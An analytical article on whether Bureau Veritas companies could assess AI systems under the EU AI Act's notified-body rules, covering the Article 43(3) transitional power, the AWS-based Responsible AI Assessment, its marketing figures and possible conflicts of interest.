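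Some notified bodies may assess AI before they obtain an AI Act designation. Under Article 43(3), a body designated under a Section A law may check high-risk AI in the products concerned if the authority already assessed the body against four paragraphs of Article 31 during its notification under that law. These paragraphs cover independence, professional competence, qualified staff, and involvement in developing, selling or using AI. The original Act contained a similar power but did not require these bodies to apply for an AI Act designation. They must now apply by 28 January 2028.

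Bureau Veritas Italia may find the condition hard to meet. It obtained its medical-device designation in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the health ministry can't have checked whether the company's staff had the knowledge of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that Article 31(11) demands. The ministry probably checked their knowledge of medical software, which might be enough on a lenient reading. On a strict reading, the ministry would first have to reassess the company. Article 43(3) requires evidence from "the existing notification" but does not specify how a body should show customers that it qualifies.

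How long the power lasts is also uncertain. Recital 18 describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end in late January 2028. If the recital is right, the power would allow early assessments but expire six months before manufacturers had to comply, on 2 August 2028.

Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A body that applied in time could therefore argue that it may continue until the authority decides on its application. Recitals help to interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, which supports this longer reading. However, under Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out conformity assessments. Article 43(3) must be an exception to that rule, and authorities may be reluctant to extend it beyond the 18 months that the legislature described.

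Suppose the manufacturer of the fracture-detection software wants a certificate in May 2028, and Bureau Veritas Italia is still waiting for an answer to the designation application it made in December 2027. Bureau Veritas Italia could issue the certificate under the longer reading, provided it met the condition on its earlier notification, but not under the recital. The manufacturer would then have to look for a designated body at the same time as many of its competitors.

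Article 43(3) also leaves open whether a body would keep the temporary power if its application were refused, and whether certificates already issued under that power would stay valid. A body that missed the January deadline could still apply for designation, because Recital 18 allows applications during and after the 18 months, but it would probably lose the temporary power. The safest course for Bureau Veritas Italia would be to apply early enough to have a decision before August 2028, without relying on the temporary power.

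### Timing and the other candidates

That may be difficult if authorities are slow to open their procedures. After the Council and Parliament reached a deal on the omnibus, Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, said it expected that designation procedures might not start until early 2027, after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing measures. Notified bodies would then have less than two years to obtain their designations and assess their clients' products. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline, partly because late standards would make each assessment more complex.

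Its members would benefit from a longer transition, but Bureau Veritas Italia's history gives the warning some support. After the medical-device rules changed in 2021, the company could not issue new certificates for more than fourteen months. That gap does not show how long an AI Act designation would take, but a fourteen-month procedure that began in January 2027 would end in March 2028, about five months before the rules for AI in products start to apply.

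DEKRA, a competing German testing and certification group, obtained an accreditation for biometric AI in March 2026. The accreditation would shorten the objection period to two weeks, but it is not a notification. BSI, another competitor, said in 2025 that it was working towards designation. Its EU notified body is in the Netherlands, where a draft law of April 2026 proposed ten sectoral notifying authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

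No Bureau Veritas company appears to have announced an application or a designation under the AI Act. Bureau Veritas Italia's inventory predates the omnibus by five months, so it would not show a later application. An application need not be public, but NANDO would list a completed designation with the company's number and AI codes.

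## What Bureau Veritas has said and sold on the AI Act

Bureau Veritas already sells assessments of AI systems, which any company may sell without a designation. Its main offering is a voluntary audit that uses software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In a press release of 1 April, Bureau Veritas (2026) presented the audit as a way for European companies to assess and demonstrate their compliance with the AI Act. The omnibus had not yet postponed the high-risk rules, so many of them were still due to apply four months later.

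The group aims the audit at large and mid-sized companies. It planned to start in the second quarter of 2026 in France, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, and to expand beyond Europe later. In the UK, where the AI Act is not domestic law, the audit relies on international standards instead.

### How the audit works

After a pre-audit, the auditors review the client's documents, visit its site and test the AI system directly. The client receives a report on its AI maturity, meaning how well developed its controls are, with recommendations for improving them.

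The auditors assess eight "pillars". *Responsible AI Assessment*, Bureau Veritas' product page for the same service, lists them as explainability, transparency, controllability, fairness, safety, robustness, privacy and security, and governance. Under controllability, for example, the auditors ask whether people can monitor the AI system and intervene effectively. The press release listed privacy and security separately and left out safety.

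The AWS software is called AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI), and it automates much of the document review and testing. AWS's *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?* explains how it assesses each control:

1. AIRI extracts the criteria from the chosen framework, such as an ISO standard or a company policy.
2. It collects evidence from the client's architecture documents, system configurations and internal policies.
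3. It compares the evidence with the criteria and judges whether the control works.
4. It repeats the evaluation several times. If the answers vary widely, it refers the question to a person.

AWS gives the example of an office assistant with access to email, calendars and customer records. The assistant passed just over half of the hundreds of controls AIRI checked, and AIRI rated its overall risk as medium. AIRI reported eight critical and seven high-severity findings, mostly about safety, controllability and security.

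Repeating an evaluation helps detect ambiguous evidence, but it can't detect an error that AIRI makes every time. If a client's policy describes a human check that staff never carry out, AIRI could mark the check as present in every run. The site visit and the auditors' own judgement therefore matter a great deal. Bureau Veritas says it adapted AIRI to its audit processes and that qualified auditors control all critical decisions.

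According to the press release, automation cuts an audit from several weeks to a few days. The company gives no measurements for this claim. The time saved comes from the document review and testing, not the site visit. The automated tests may also suit some clients better than others. The sales sheet, Bureau Veritas' *Turn EU AI Compliance into a Competitive Advantage*, describes them as validation of generative AI, but many high-risk systems, such as software that looks for fractures in X-rays, need not be generative.

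### Why the report is not a certificate

The maturity report has no legal role in the AI Act's conformity assessment, so a provider cannot rely on it to affix the CE marking. It could help the provider find gaps beforehand, but it cannot replace a notified body's certificate or, under internal control, the provider's own assessment.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could use the report to improve its human oversight before assessing itself. A company that sells emotion-recognition cameras to shops could do the same, but it would still have to hire a notified body if it needed one. Many clients would not need a CE marking, because Bureau Veritas also offers the audit to companies that only use AI systems made by others.

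Bureau Veritas is inconsistent about whether the assessment amounts to certification. In the product page's list of common questions, it states that the assessment does not replace certification and is "not a formal compliance audit", but in the sales sheet it promises a "credible third-party certification report". The first description is accurate, and a buyer who relied on the second could wrongly believe that the report fulfilled the buyer's obligations under the Act.

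Bureau Veritas sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Responsible AI Assessment borrows governance principles from this standard, but certification is a separate service. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* names the telecoms company Fastweb and Dubai Police among the certified clients. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it would not establish, for example, that a particular face-recognition system was accurate enough for police use.

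Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

| Service | What the assessor examines | Result | Role in AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Assessment | AI systems and the organisation's controls | Maturity report with recommendations | None; may help a company prepare |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's AI management system | Certificate for the management system | None; may help a company prepare |
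| Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII | The provider's quality system and the high-risk AI system | AI Act certificate or a reasoned refusal | Compulsory for some systems |

### The figures in the marketing

The press release supports the need for the audit with three figures, all of which need qualification: 68% of companies struggle to interpret the Act, 60% have not yet set up the governance it requires, and non-compliance can cost up to 7% of annual revenue.

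Bureau Veritas attributes the first two figures to an AWS survey, *Unlocking France's AI Potential 2025*. But AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) takes the 68% from a different survey, of businesses across Europe, that the consultancy Strand Partners carried out for AWS. AWS's summary of the French survey (2025) also reports 68%, but as the share of French start-ups that had adopted AI. The French survey may have found 68% on both questions, but a mistaken footnote seems more likely.

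The sales sheet changes the meaning of the 68% figure again, giving it as the share of companies that "lack governance frameworks". This is a different claim, because a company can have a governance framework and still find a law hard to interpret. The 60% figure has no clear support beyond the press release, and AWS's summary of the French survey does not mention it.

Even the well-supported version of the 68% figure comes from an interested party, AWS, which sells AI services. AWS used the European survey to argue for clearer regulation, citing businesses' estimate that compliance accounts for 40% of their IT spending. The survey is reasonable evidence that many businesses find the Act confusing, but it does not show how many of them need an audit.

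The 7% maximum applies only to prohibited practices, for which Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would therefore risk up to €140 million for a prohibited practice and €60 million for a high-risk breach. An employer that unlawfully used emotion recognition on its staff would risk the higher fine. The seller of the recruitment software would normally risk the lower one, and only once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

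### Statements about becoming a notified body

None of Bureau Veritas's material on the AWS-based audit mentions a plan to become a notified body under the AI Act. The press release quotes Marc Roussel, the group's executive vice president for urbanization and assurance, on combining Bureau Veritas's knowledge of compliance with AWS's knowledge of AI. He calls the offering unique on the market but does not discuss conformity assessment under the Act. On the product page, Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity offers to prepare clients for future conformity assessments but does not say who would carry them out.

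The group also promoted the audit at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Bureau Veritas (2026) announced a 25-minute session there on 19 June with Jean-Baptiste Gillet, industry director at Bureau Veritas France. The planned topics were the difficulty of complying with AI regulation, the main risks of AI, and the role of independent audits. The announcement does not mention notified bodies.

The closest thing to a policy position comes from Bogdan Tobol, the group's global product manager for cybersecurity. In Bureau Veritas' *How to Ensure a Safe and Secure Use of AI?*, he notes that strict standards already govern management systems for matters such as information security, and calls on organisations and lawmakers to hold AI to the same requirements. His argument for standards and management systems implies nothing about whether a group company will seek designation.

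BSI has been open about seeking designation. Bureau Veritas's sales material does not mention whether it will do the same, but this is weak evidence about its plans. The group may be waiting for national authorities to open their procedures, or it may have addressed the question elsewhere, such as with investors.

### Could the audit conflict with a later designation?

The audit does not conflict with the AI Act's rules for notified bodies as long as the company selling it is not a notified body. If a Bureau Veritas company became one, it would have to be independent of providers and their competitors. Article 31(5) would also bar the company, its top managers and its assessors from any activity, particularly consultancy, that might compromise their judgement or integrity in the assessments for which it is notified.

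The AWS-based audit has some features of consultancy. The auditors recommend ways to fix the problems they find, and many clients then hire Bureau Veritas to help implement the improvements, according to the product page. If Bureau Veritas later assessed the same AI system, it could be judging its own advice. The client might also expect a favourable result after paying for that advice.

The rules are clearer for ordinary certification audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, auditors may report a failure but must not suggest how to fix it. The standard also treats consultancy by a related company as a significant threat to impartiality. One recognised remedy is for the certification body to wait at least two years before certifying the client's system. This already matters for a client that buys help with AI governance from one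 Bureau Veritas company and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from another.

AWS sells AI services, and in its own version of AIRI, each recommendation points to specific AWS products that could fix the problem. It is unclear whether Bureau Veritas kept this feature. If it did, a nominally independent audit could steer clients towards AWS, which made the audit software. AWS's competitors might also hesitate to let AWS software process their technical files.

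Bureau Veritas would have reasonable answers to much of this. The audit is voluntary and leads to no legal decision. The product page describes the assessment as independent and the follow-up work as optional. The company that gives the advice may be legally separate from the one that would seek designation. Article 31(5) applies to the notified body and its people and does not expressly cover every company in its group, so advice from Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity would not automatically disqualify Bureau Veritas Italia.

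The Medical Device Regulation applies its independence requirements to the larger organisation as well as to the notified body, so Bureau Veritas Italia would have to consider what other group companies had done for a manufacturer of medical AI, even if those companies are legally separate. Under Article 33 of the AI Act, if a notified body gives part of an assessment to a subsidiary or subcontractor, that company must also meet the requirements of Article 31. The provider must agree to the arrangement, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work.

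This could be awkward if the group's AI specialists work mainly for the companies that sell advice. Bureau Veritas' *AI Security Services* offers the assessment alongside penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's AI systems, and training for engineers, managers and board members. Bureau Veritas Italia might want these specialists to test a trained model, but their employer would then have to satisfy the consultancy rule too. Building a separate team would avoid the problem but cost more.

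Suppose the maker of the fracture-detection software buys the AWS-based audit, and Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity then helps the maker rewrite its procedure for checking training data. A year later, the maker asks Bureau Veritas Italia to certify the same software. Even if different people did the work, Bureau Veritas Italia would be assessing a procedure that its sister company had helped write, and refusing the assignment would be the safest choice. If the audit had covered the maker's internal office chatbot and led to no further work, the conflict would be much weaker.

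A notifying authority would therefore need to know which legal entity gave the advice, whether that entity only identified gaps or also designed the solutions, and whether the advice concerned the AI system under assessment. It would also have to check how much time had passed since the advice and whether the two companies shared managers, staff or financial targets. It would need to establish whether AWS had made the AI system, competed with its provider or only hosted it, and whether the notified body planned to use AIRI in the assessment.
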